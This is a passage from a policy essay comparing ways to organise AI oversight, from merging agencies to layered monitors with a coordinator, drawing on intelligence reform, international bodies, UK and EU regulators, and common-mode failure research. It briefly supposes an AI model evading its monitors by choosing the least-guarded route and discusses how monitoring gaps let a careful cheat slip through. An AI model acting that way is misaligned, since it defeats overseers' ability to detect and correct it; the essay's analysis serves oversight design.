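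The proposal stopped well short of a full merger. It followed the American armed forces, in which the Army, Navy and Air Force train and equip their own people but a joint commander directs them in the field. The Commission did want to merge some functions, such as secret paramilitary operations, which it would have moved from the CIA to the Defense Department. It opposed the separate domestic intelligence agency that Posner favoured, partly because another agency would make information sharing harder. It also conceded that a centre with authority to plan other agencies' work might "concentrate too much power in one place".

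### What Congress enacted

Congress created the director and the centre in December 2004 but gave them weaker powers than the Commission had proposed. RAND's *The Next Steps in Reshaping Intelligence* (Treverton, 2005) describes how the House of Representatives cut back a Senate bill that had closely followed the Commission's proposals.

| | Commission's proposal | 2004 law |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The director receives the national intelligence budget, divides it among the agencies and can move it to new priorities | Money still flows through the Defense Department; the director can move at most 5 percent of an agency's budget or $150 million a year, whichever is smaller |
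| Staff | The director sets personnel policy and helps to move people between agencies | The director sets policy for civilians only, and can move at most 100 people to each new intelligence centre without bargaining |
| Appointments | The director approves the nominees to lead the main agencies | The director can veto most agency heads, but need only be consulted on the Defense Intelligence Agency's |
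| Location | Executive Office of the President | Explicitly outside it |

Treverton called the result a "hunting license" rather than a full mandate. He welcomed having someone in charge at last, but thought the main proposals depended on one another, so partial reform might be worse than none. The law also added an office above the existing agencies, providing for 500 new positions and 150 transferred from elsewhere.

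In *Not so smart intelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2006), Zegart judged the early results harshly, writing that creating the post had set off "huge turf wars". While the director's office fought over who would brief the president and who would staff assignments, the Pentagon expanded its own intelligence work, with some units duplicating what other agencies did. Information sharing had improved, but from a very low level. Analysts from different agencies sat in the same room at the National Counterterrorism Center but had different clearances and saw different information. The information was stored on nearly 30 incompatible networks, and an analyst needed six computers to reach them all.

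Consolidators can reply that this was not a fair test because no real consolidation took place, and the table is good evidence for that. In *Legal Echoes*, Warner (2006) compares the 2004 law with the National Security Act of 1947 and notes that several of the bills before Congress would have reshaped the agencies more radically than the final law did. The turf wars Zegart described are what one would expect if a new director had broad duties but had to bargain for people and money. Her article also appeared less than two years after the law passed, which is early to judge a reorganisation of this size.

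The reply works less well for Homeland Security, where the merger was real. In 2004 the Commission found that the department's intelligence directorate could not yet combine information from the department's own components, such as the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the border agencies, even though they all had the same secretary. The directorate was young and might have improved, but its difficulties show that merging agencies removes the formal barriers between them without removing the practical ones.

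Even a director with full powers might not have corrected the worst errors. Treverton thought the new post was only indirectly connected to the failures of 2001. The mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons rested on a presumption that nearly everyone shared, including opponents of the war, and he doubted that any reorganisation could have changed it. A single body that tests AI models might be just as mistaken about what a dangerous model looks like.

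The agencies with the most to lose from the 2004 intelligence reform had allies in Congress, who weakened it. Warner, who worked in the new director's office, noted that the drafters of the 1947 law had kept its intelligence provisions short and vague, hoping to avoid scrutiny by legislators. Both laws followed a national trauma, and he counted no other rewrite of the intelligence statutes on that scale. If legislatures usually weaken plans to consolidate agencies, a government choosing how to oversee AI should compare its present arrangement with the weakened version it is likely to get.

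Supporters of consolidation could answer that AI oversight is new, so merging small bodies now would be easier than merging large ones after they have gained budgets, allies and jurisdiction. This argument holds for purpose-built testing centres, but much less for the older ministries and regulators that make up most of the bodies with AI mandates. Merging early also means choosing a structure before anyone knows which testing methods work, the mistake Landau warned against.

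### One committee in Congress

The Commission thought that reforming the executive branch would fail unless Congress reorganised too, because agencies that answer to many committees receive many sets of instructions. Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, which one expert witness thought might be the single largest obstacle to the department's development.

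*How to Do It?* therefore recommended one principal committee in each chamber for homeland security. For intelligence, it offered a choice between a joint committee of both chambers and a single committee in each with power over both programmes and money. Either would be small, with perhaps seven or nine members from each chamber, so that every member felt responsible. Members would serve without fixed terms so that they could build up expertise. Four would also sit on other committees with an interest in intelligence, to represent those interests.

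Congress did little of this. Ten years after the attacks, Zegart called it the least reformed part of the American intelligence system. The Commission had expected members to resist, noting that committee assignments matter to them almost as much as the maps of their districts.

AI legislation has met the same obstacle. In June 2026 two House members released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills. In July the Science Committee passed the bills assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

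In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, suggesting a select committee on AI with enough "power and resources" to help senators keep up with the technology. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

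Both Democrats had already tried to calm such fears. Hickenlooper wrote that his committee could complement the existing ones, and IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that Van Hollen's would not change their legislative responsibilities. Such a committee could hold hearings and develop expertise. But it would be an addition to the committees that already handle AI, so an AI agency would have to answer to one more set of legislators, when the Commission had wanted to reduce the number.

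### One international body or several

Even a strong national regulator governs only the developers within its jurisdiction. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine whether the world should have one body for AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

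A central body can carry more political weight than several separate ones. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend the protocol to deal with them.

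The second argument for a single body is efficiency. When there are many forums, governments and civil-society groups have to pay for travel, reporting and staff for each one, and the poorest are the first to drop out. The forums also compete for the same machine-learning specialists.

One argument against centralisation is that international agreements can take years to reach. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few countries have most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. AI models have improved enormously since 2020, so a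 body that took eleven years to set up, as Kyoto did, might start with rules for systems no longer in use.

Central bodies can also be brittle, either because they cannot adapt or because one interest gains control of them. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s, and companies had undue influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. A decentralised arrangement would collapse in the same way only if all its institutions failed at once, which is Landau's argument applied internationally. However, powerful countries and companies can afford to send representatives to every forum, so having many forums does not rule out capture.

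A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change included few legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. This left every other party with a weaker agreement, and the United States later withdrew anyway. The dilemma is severe for AI because the countries that lead in the technology are the ones that would have to accept strict rules.

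Having several institutions lets countries shop for the forum that suits them. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN Conference on Trade and Development, richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines took the issue elsewhere and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons.

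The evidence on coordination is mixed. Trade rules began as regional and bilateral treaties that eventually came together in the WTO, so a fragmented system can organise itself, but this took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that much depends on design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended deciding whether to centralise only after watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps.

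Their cases illustrate each consideration well but cannot show how much weight each should have. The WTO may owe its strength more to American support than to its structure, as they acknowledge. If the real obstacle is that leading powers do not want rules, merging institutions will not remove it and may use up scarce political attention.

### Proposals for a world framework in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails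 for AI* (2026), he wanted countries to do this through two existing UN bodies: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel, which gives them all the same evidence.

This is a modest form of centralisation. The Romanian news agency Mediafax (2026) reported that the summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, and the UN's technology envoy said that the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. Countries would share standards and terms while national authorities kept the power to enforce them. Those authorities have very unequal capacity. By the UN's figures, high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, and low-income countries have six.

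Other proposals would create a new organisation. In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The register would fill the gap that Schwab and colleagues found in incident reporting. A single body has an advantage here because a fault shared by several companies' models is easiest to see in one list.

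Trager (2026), in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, saw little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now and proposed an international standards body instead. One of his models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up by declaration in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly, rather than inspecting the banks itself, and lists the countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then cut their dealings with those countries. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. According to a summary of the proposal by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the AI body would likewise certify countries, these countries would trade AI technology only with others that met the standards, and governments could set up the body within months.

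Founding the body by declaration would avoid the long negotiations that Cihon and colleagues feared, and leaving inspection to national regulators would make it easier for governments to join. But the threat of exclusion works best on countries that need to buy the technology, and less well on the United States and China, which produce most of it.

A commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), proposes that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU countries and others put pressure on AI companies by making access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. More than 30 political leaders had already endorsed creating an international AI agency.

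Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. The American security laws of 1947 and 2004 fit that pattern. Governments that agreed on a world body in the months after a disaster would have little time to design it, so they would run a high risk of locking in a bad one.

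## The case for many monitors and one coordinator

The third position, many monitors with one coordinator, separates finding dangers from deciding who should act on them. The coordinator collects findings, assigns follow-up, and looks for risks that nobody is watching.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, made a detailed legal case for coordinating agencies instead of merging them. They argued that Congress can seldom merge agencies and that a merger may only move the problem inside the new agency. Years after Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, agencies dealing with drug trafficking and immigration were still disputing jurisdiction, and GAO warned that they might duplicate investigations and endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi thought that well-chosen coordination could keep the benefits of overlap and remove much of the confusion.

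### Six layers of monitoring

Layered monitoring uses different kinds of checks in sequence, so that one may catch a danger another missed. For frontier AI, the layers range from the developer's own staff to foreign inspectors.

The developer's staff can see the most, including the training data, the model's internal workings, records of how customers use it, and models the company never releases. But they report to managers who may lose money if a release is late. They also know little about rival companies' models, and they may not watch everything they could. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning training runs when the review began. The company has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

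Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do not profit from an early release, and those that test for several companies can compare models. But they see only the versions a company shows them, for as long as it allows, and they usually don't see how customers use the model later. Their findings typically go to the developer first, and the public sees only what the access agreement permits.

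Government testers can contribute secret knowledge of weapons and hostile hackers, and they report to other parts of government as well as to the developer. But they too depend on access to the models, and in 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American ones. UK AISI has since resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

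Incident reports show what went wrong in real use, including faults that appear only when a model works with other software. They usually come after the harm, and they omit whatever nobody notices or admits. In the EU, these reports go to the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes three further channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on somebody else's model, respectively.

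Overseers of computing power monitor the hardware rather than the model. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, so a cloud company could alert a regulator to a large training run that the developer had not declared, though it could not say what the resulting model could do. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would make cloud companies and data centres answer to a national regulator.

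The outermost layer is international verification, in which one country checks another's claims about its developers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what an inspector would have to establish:

- the developer trained and ran its declared models as it claims;
- those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test;
- known data centres did no undeclared work;
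- nobody has hidden data centres large enough to break the rules.

They proposed six "layers" for answering these four questions. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could answer all four without the other layers. Three layers monitor hardware. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips did, network devices could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure electricity use to check whether it is consistent with the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

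Hardware methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they depend on unfinished research, and a government may not trust the company that made the chips. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, though they may fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation. Most of the six methods would miss work done on a small number of chips.

Baker and colleagues examined methods rather than which organisations should use them, but they cited a precedent for separating inspection from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance with nuclear rules and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

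### How layers differ from duplicates

A duplicate repeats an existing check, so it has the same blind spots, while a layer uses different evidence. For example, a power meter and a whistleblower provide such different evidence that a trick that defeats one is unlikely to defeat the other.

Where checks are placed matters most when somebody is trying to hide something. As Baker and colleagues point out, a careful cheat will take the route least likely to be detected, so the arrangement is only as good as its weakest point. The table below gives invented chances of detection for their four questions. It assumes that a second check is as good as the first and independent of it.

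| Way to cheat | One check on each | Second check on the best-guarded route | Second check on the worst-guarded route |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about how a model was trained | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| False test results | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hidden data centre | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Chance of catching a careful cheat | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

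An extra check on the first route won't stop a careful cheat, who will use a hidden data centre anyway. The body that guards the first route may not know that the last one is almost unguarded. A coordinator that heard from all four bodies could see where the next check should go, which is perhaps the best argument for having one.

Nobody chooses where accidental faults occur, so an extra check anywhere helps in proportion to how common faults are there. A model that tried to evade its monitors would be closer to a cheat, who chooses where to break the rules.

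Layers can also share a weakness. Outside evaluators and government testers may use different methods, but both may still depend on the developer to give them the right version of the model.

### Dividing audits between public and private bodies

A layered scheme needs some way of deciding who performs each check. In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Their cases included certifying aircraft, protecting nuclear plants from hackers, approving radio devices and auditing company accounts. From these they derived a procedure in three steps:

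1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if the risks are large or poorly understood, if the company's claims are hard to verify, or if the auditor must see sensitive information. Critical audits should go to a public body or to auditors it appoints, because an auditor whom the company selects has a reason to be lenient.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms, whose capacity is more flexible.
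3. Choose the kind of auditor whose independence and capacity fit the first two answers.

In nuclear cybersecurity, a failure could be catastrophic and there are few operators, so public bodies judge the audits. Radio devices are numerous and comparatively harmless, and private testers do most of the checking.

For frontier AI, the procedure assigns public bodies any test for critical risks that requires access to the model's internal workings, or at least more access than an ordinary user has. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management procedures, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard benchmarks.

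Stein and colleagues saw that this division could leave the public body uninformed. Those with inside access learn the most and may keep their findings private, as oil companies did with their climate research. Stein and colleagues therefore wanted the public body to have a right to information from both auditors and developers. That right would let it coordinate the private monitors as well as run its own tests.

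Nine cases cannot prove that the pattern works, and Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the regimes were. They assumed that a regime suited to its industry would be effective. They also estimated that a public body covering the American AI industry would need hundreds of auditing staff, a rough figure they reached by scaling the staff of other regulators to an industry with $25 billion in revenue.

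### What agencies can make one another do

Once several bodies have their tasks, a coordinator needs ways to make them act on one another's findings. Freeman and Rossi catalogued the tools that American agencies use. The first five rows of the table list forms of consultation from least to most binding.

| Tool | What it compels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before registering a pesticide |
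| Required consultation | The agency must ask for advice | Agencies consult wildlife officials about projects that could harm endangered species |
| Public response | The agency must publish the advice and its reply | EPA answers the agriculture and health departments on pesticide regulations |
| Default position | The agency must follow the advice unless it conflicts with a legal duty, and must publish its reasons | The federal energy regulator licenses hydroelectric dams |
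| Concurrence | The agency cannot act without another's consent | The Interior Department needs EPA's agreement to rules on coal-mining waste |
| Memorandum of understanding | Very little, since courts generally will not enforce it | Two regulators agreed in 1954 that only one of them would pursue a given drug advertiser |
| Joint rule | Agencies adopt the same text, which has legal force | EPA and the highway-safety agency set standards for cars |

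A requirement can have more force than its wording suggests. Wildlife officials' advice on endangered species is technically not binding, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court, so in practice the officials have something close to a veto.

Joint rules take the most work. In 2009 American carmakers faced the prospect of three sets of standards: one for fuel economy, a second for greenhouse gases, and a third from California that thirteen other states had adopted. EPA and the highway-safety agency wrote a single rule together, and their staff often met daily to do it. California agreed to accept the rule, so a manufacturer could satisfy all the regulators with one national fleet. Such cooperation is unusual: only 3.9 percent of federal rules in 2010 were joint rules. For frontier AI, the equivalent might be one incident form or one testing standard that several regulators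 accepted.

Naming a lead agency may achieve little without other tools. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. The department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but applicants still had to go to each agency separately. A second agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that managed the land, or to the energy regulator where those departments were not involved. It also set deadlines and created a single record for all the agencies to use.

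ACUS, which advises the US government on administrative procedure, based an official recommendation on Freeman and Rossi's study. But Freeman and Rossi did not want every pair of agencies to coordinate. In workplace safety, one agency writes and enforces the rules, and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. The commission would be less impartial if it settled its views with the enforcer beforehand, and so would a body that heard appeals from AI developers.

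### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

Britain has several monitors and weak coordination between them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that in 2022 the government told existing regulators to govern AI lightly, at the point of use. After ChatGPT appeared, the government added the testing institute that became UK AISI, but did not regulate how companies develop frontier models. International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* names the data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office), the competition authority and the communications regulator Ofcom among the bodies responsible for AI.

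These three founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. The forum helps them plan joint work and avoid contradicting one another. It cannot give its members orders, and each must still carry out its own statutory duties.

The Information Commissioner's Office has regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports*, and AISI tests both companies' models. Their mandates cover the same companies without duplicating each other, because the Information Commissioner's Office is concerned with personal data and AISI with dangerous capabilities.

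The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper prepared with people from industry, universities and civil society, argued that AISI should stay out of regulation because developers cooperate with it as a trusted technical body, and the power to punish them would threaten that trust. The paper instead recommended a statute that would make AISI independent of ministers and allow it to share what it learns with the sector regulators. Its tools and access could then serve all the regulators, so none would have to build its own laboratory. But the regulators might struggle to use what AISI told them, because the government had allocated £10 million to improve their capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI.

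Events in 2026 partly supported the argument about trust. AISI obtained access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies without any legal right to test them. But the American ban on foreign testers showed that a developer's goodwill is not enough if its own government objects. A regulator could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, though a company could not meet that condition while the ban was in force.

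On 12 October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that he planned to set up a specialist group to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are to develop the methods together. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

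A week later the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it investigate AI incidents. Commentators disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, who works for an AI security company, described it in *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after an incident caused by loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Companies could still keep near misses to themselves, on Miller's reading. An MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

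Some members of the House of Lords proposed amendments that would give AISI statutory powers and create a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government opposed the single regulator. However, it gave AISI another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will be another monitor, so someone will have to combine its findings with those of the others.

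By early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to take personal charge of defending the country against AI risks. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* links this promise to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI. AISI had to write to the prime minister to get the attention of somebody with power.

### The European Union's AI Office and national authorities

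In the EU, the main coordinator, the AI Office, is also an enforcer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems in their countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

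Two further bodies connect these overseers. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and advises on applying the law consistently, but it cannot overrule a national authority. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model endangers the EU as a whole, and the AI Office has the power to follow up.

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The office sent one to developers, asking about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the replies are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

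The EU has also centralised some supervision. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, partly to remove duplicate burdens on companies. The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for such systems, and it also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

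If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a different company builds a hospital tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool. This division is simpler for the developer, but a fault in the model might first be noticed in the hospital. A national authority that cannot get information about the model can ask the AI Office for it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official said the AI Office would also monitor concerns raised by national regulators and citizens.

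The arrangement depends on having enough people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that 36 people worked in the EU unit that evaluates models, far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need. Some governments were also late to appoint national authorities. UK AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but lacks the EU's legal powers.

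### Can a coordinator without authority settle anything?

Advocates of consolidation say that a coordinator adds a layer of meetings and reports without changing who makes the real decisions. Some evidence supports them. The Department of Energy could not get other agencies to review permits together, even though it had the title of lead agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to bargain for money and staff. Freeman and Rossi conceded that memoranda can languish for years, and that a disgruntled agency can block one by refusing to cooperate.

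A coordinator can have some authority without absorbing the other bodies. It could have a legal right to receive every serious finding. It could also recommend action to an enforcer, which would have to follow the advice or publish a legal reason for refusing. A similar rule applies to hydroelectric dams. Neither power would give the coordinator control of another body's staff or tests.

The coordinator would also need a way to close gaps. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress kept nearly all the existing financial regulators and created a council of their heads to watch for risks to the whole system. The council can place a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. This lets it assign a neglected risk to a supervisor without supervising the company itself. Even with the council in place, Freeman and Rossi still counted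 information sharing among the regulators' main challenges. An AI coordinator with a similar power could assign faults that span several developers to one named tester.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry that would supply a coordinator with information. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about a model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Because the registry's staff would see every developer's disclosures, they might notice that one company had found a dangerous capability for which the others had not yet tested.

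Under Hadfield's plan, business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, or face penalties. The government could then quickly halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration. This power would answer the complaint about authority, but a registry that held it would already be a kind of regulator. Hadfield hopes that any agencies that later proved necessary would develop from the registry.

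A stronger coordinator's mistakes can also do more damage. Suppose three independent monitors each have a 60 percent chance of detecting a danger, so that at least one detects it 93.6 percent of the time. If every alarm has to pass through a coordinator that wrongly dismisses one real danger in five, the enforcer hears of the danger only about 75 percent of the time. With just two monitors reporting directly to the enforcer, it would hear 84 percent of the time. A government could avoid this loss by letting each monitor take urgent findings straight to the enforcer and send the coordinator a copy.

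## Do several overseers make the same mistakes?

The detection rates calculated so far assume that oversight bodies make mistakes independently. But real testers read the same research, share some software and depend on the same companies for access. If they tend to miss the same dangers, adding a second body improves detection less than the formula implies.

Suppose again that each body misses 40 percent of dangers, but that half of those misses come from a blind spot common to all of them. Then 20 percent of dangers are invisible to everyone. Each body also misses a quarter of the remaining 80 percent, independently of the others. With n bodies, the chance that at least one detects a danger is

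0.8 × (1 − 0.25<sup>n</sup>)

| Number of bodies | Detection if all misses are independent | Detection if half the misses come from a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Never more than 80% |

A second body now adds 15 percentage points instead of 24, and a third adds less than four. Shrinking the blind spot would help more than adding bodies. If better methods halved it to 10 percent of dangers, two bodies would detect 84 percent, while no number of bodies could detect more than 80 percent with the larger blind spot.

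### Backups that fail together

A nuclear reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, relies on several parallel channels. In the 1970s engineers therefore worried about common-mode failure, where one cause defeats several checks at once. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, explained calculations by an engineer named Epler, who assumed that each channel failed by chance about once in ten years, that something disabled all the channels at once about once in a hundred years, and that operators tested the channels about every five weeks.

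On those assumptions, the chance that two channels both fail at random between tests is about 1 in 10,000. With four channels it falls to 1 in 100 million. But the chance of a common-mode failure stays at 1 in 1,000 however many channels there are, so a four-channel system is 100,000 times more likely to break down from a common-mode failure than from all four channels failing at random. The rates were assumptions, and Apostolakis thought that engineers would have to estimate the common-mode rate largely by judgement. But his main result, that a system can never be more reliable than its protection against the common cause, does not depend on them.

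Redundant parts in aircraft and rockets have failed together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had glided below the cloud. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), the industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine exploded on a DC-10, and the shrapnel cut all three of its hydraulic systems. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in 1996, the guidance computer shut down because its software had produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup was identical, so the same error shut it down within milliseconds.

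Maintenance can cause parts with no physical connection to fail together. Multiple engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 because the same mechanics had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each.

The usual remedy is to design the backup differently. Downer doubts that using separate teams is enough to ensure this, because engineers with similar training and the same specification tend to produce similar designs. A stronger version gives each device different inputs, as when aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. But the instruments are still on the same aircraft, so one violent storm can disrupt them all. In experiments Downer cites, different designs were safer than identical copies, but less safe than truly independent ones would have been.

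He also describes how the American and European aviation authorities disagreed over identically worded rules about keeping backup wiring separate. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring of the 747-400 late in its certification, so Boeing ended up with two versions of the aircraft. Overseers with the same rules can therefore reach different conclusions about the same product, though the case does not show whether the stricter interpretation prevented any accident.

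### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In software engineering, N-version programming is a method in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The method relies on the assumption that people who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

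Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

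Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their errors had been independent and their individual failure rates the same. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

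Programmers working 2,000 miles apart still made the same errors. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Californian program failed every one of those times too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computers rounded their numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes.

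About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder, so everyone makes mistakes there. Another is that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves the misconceptions people share. If the second explanation is right, careful work within each AI testing body would make its remaining mistakes more like those of the other bodies.

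Even so, redundancy greatly reduced failures in the experiment. The average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. The published counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13, against 0.4 if their errors had been independent. A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, compared with almost 2,000 if errors had been independent.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other problems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI has since made extra versions cheap to produce, which has revived interest in the method. But if a team gets every version from the same AI model, the versions don't even have separate authors, as the students' programs did.

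### The aluminium tubes

Independent experts caught an error in the American intelligence assessment of Iraq in 2002, but their objection changed very little. Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. According to the intelligence agencies' joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most of them agreed with the CIA.

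The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes. Experts at its national laboratories with first-hand knowledge of centrifuges judged the tubes too narrow and too thick-walled to be a sensible choice for centrifuges. The tubes matched those Iraq had long used for artillery rockets. The State Department's small intelligence bureau accepted the Energy experts' view and also said that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that the tubes were for rockets and found no revived programme.

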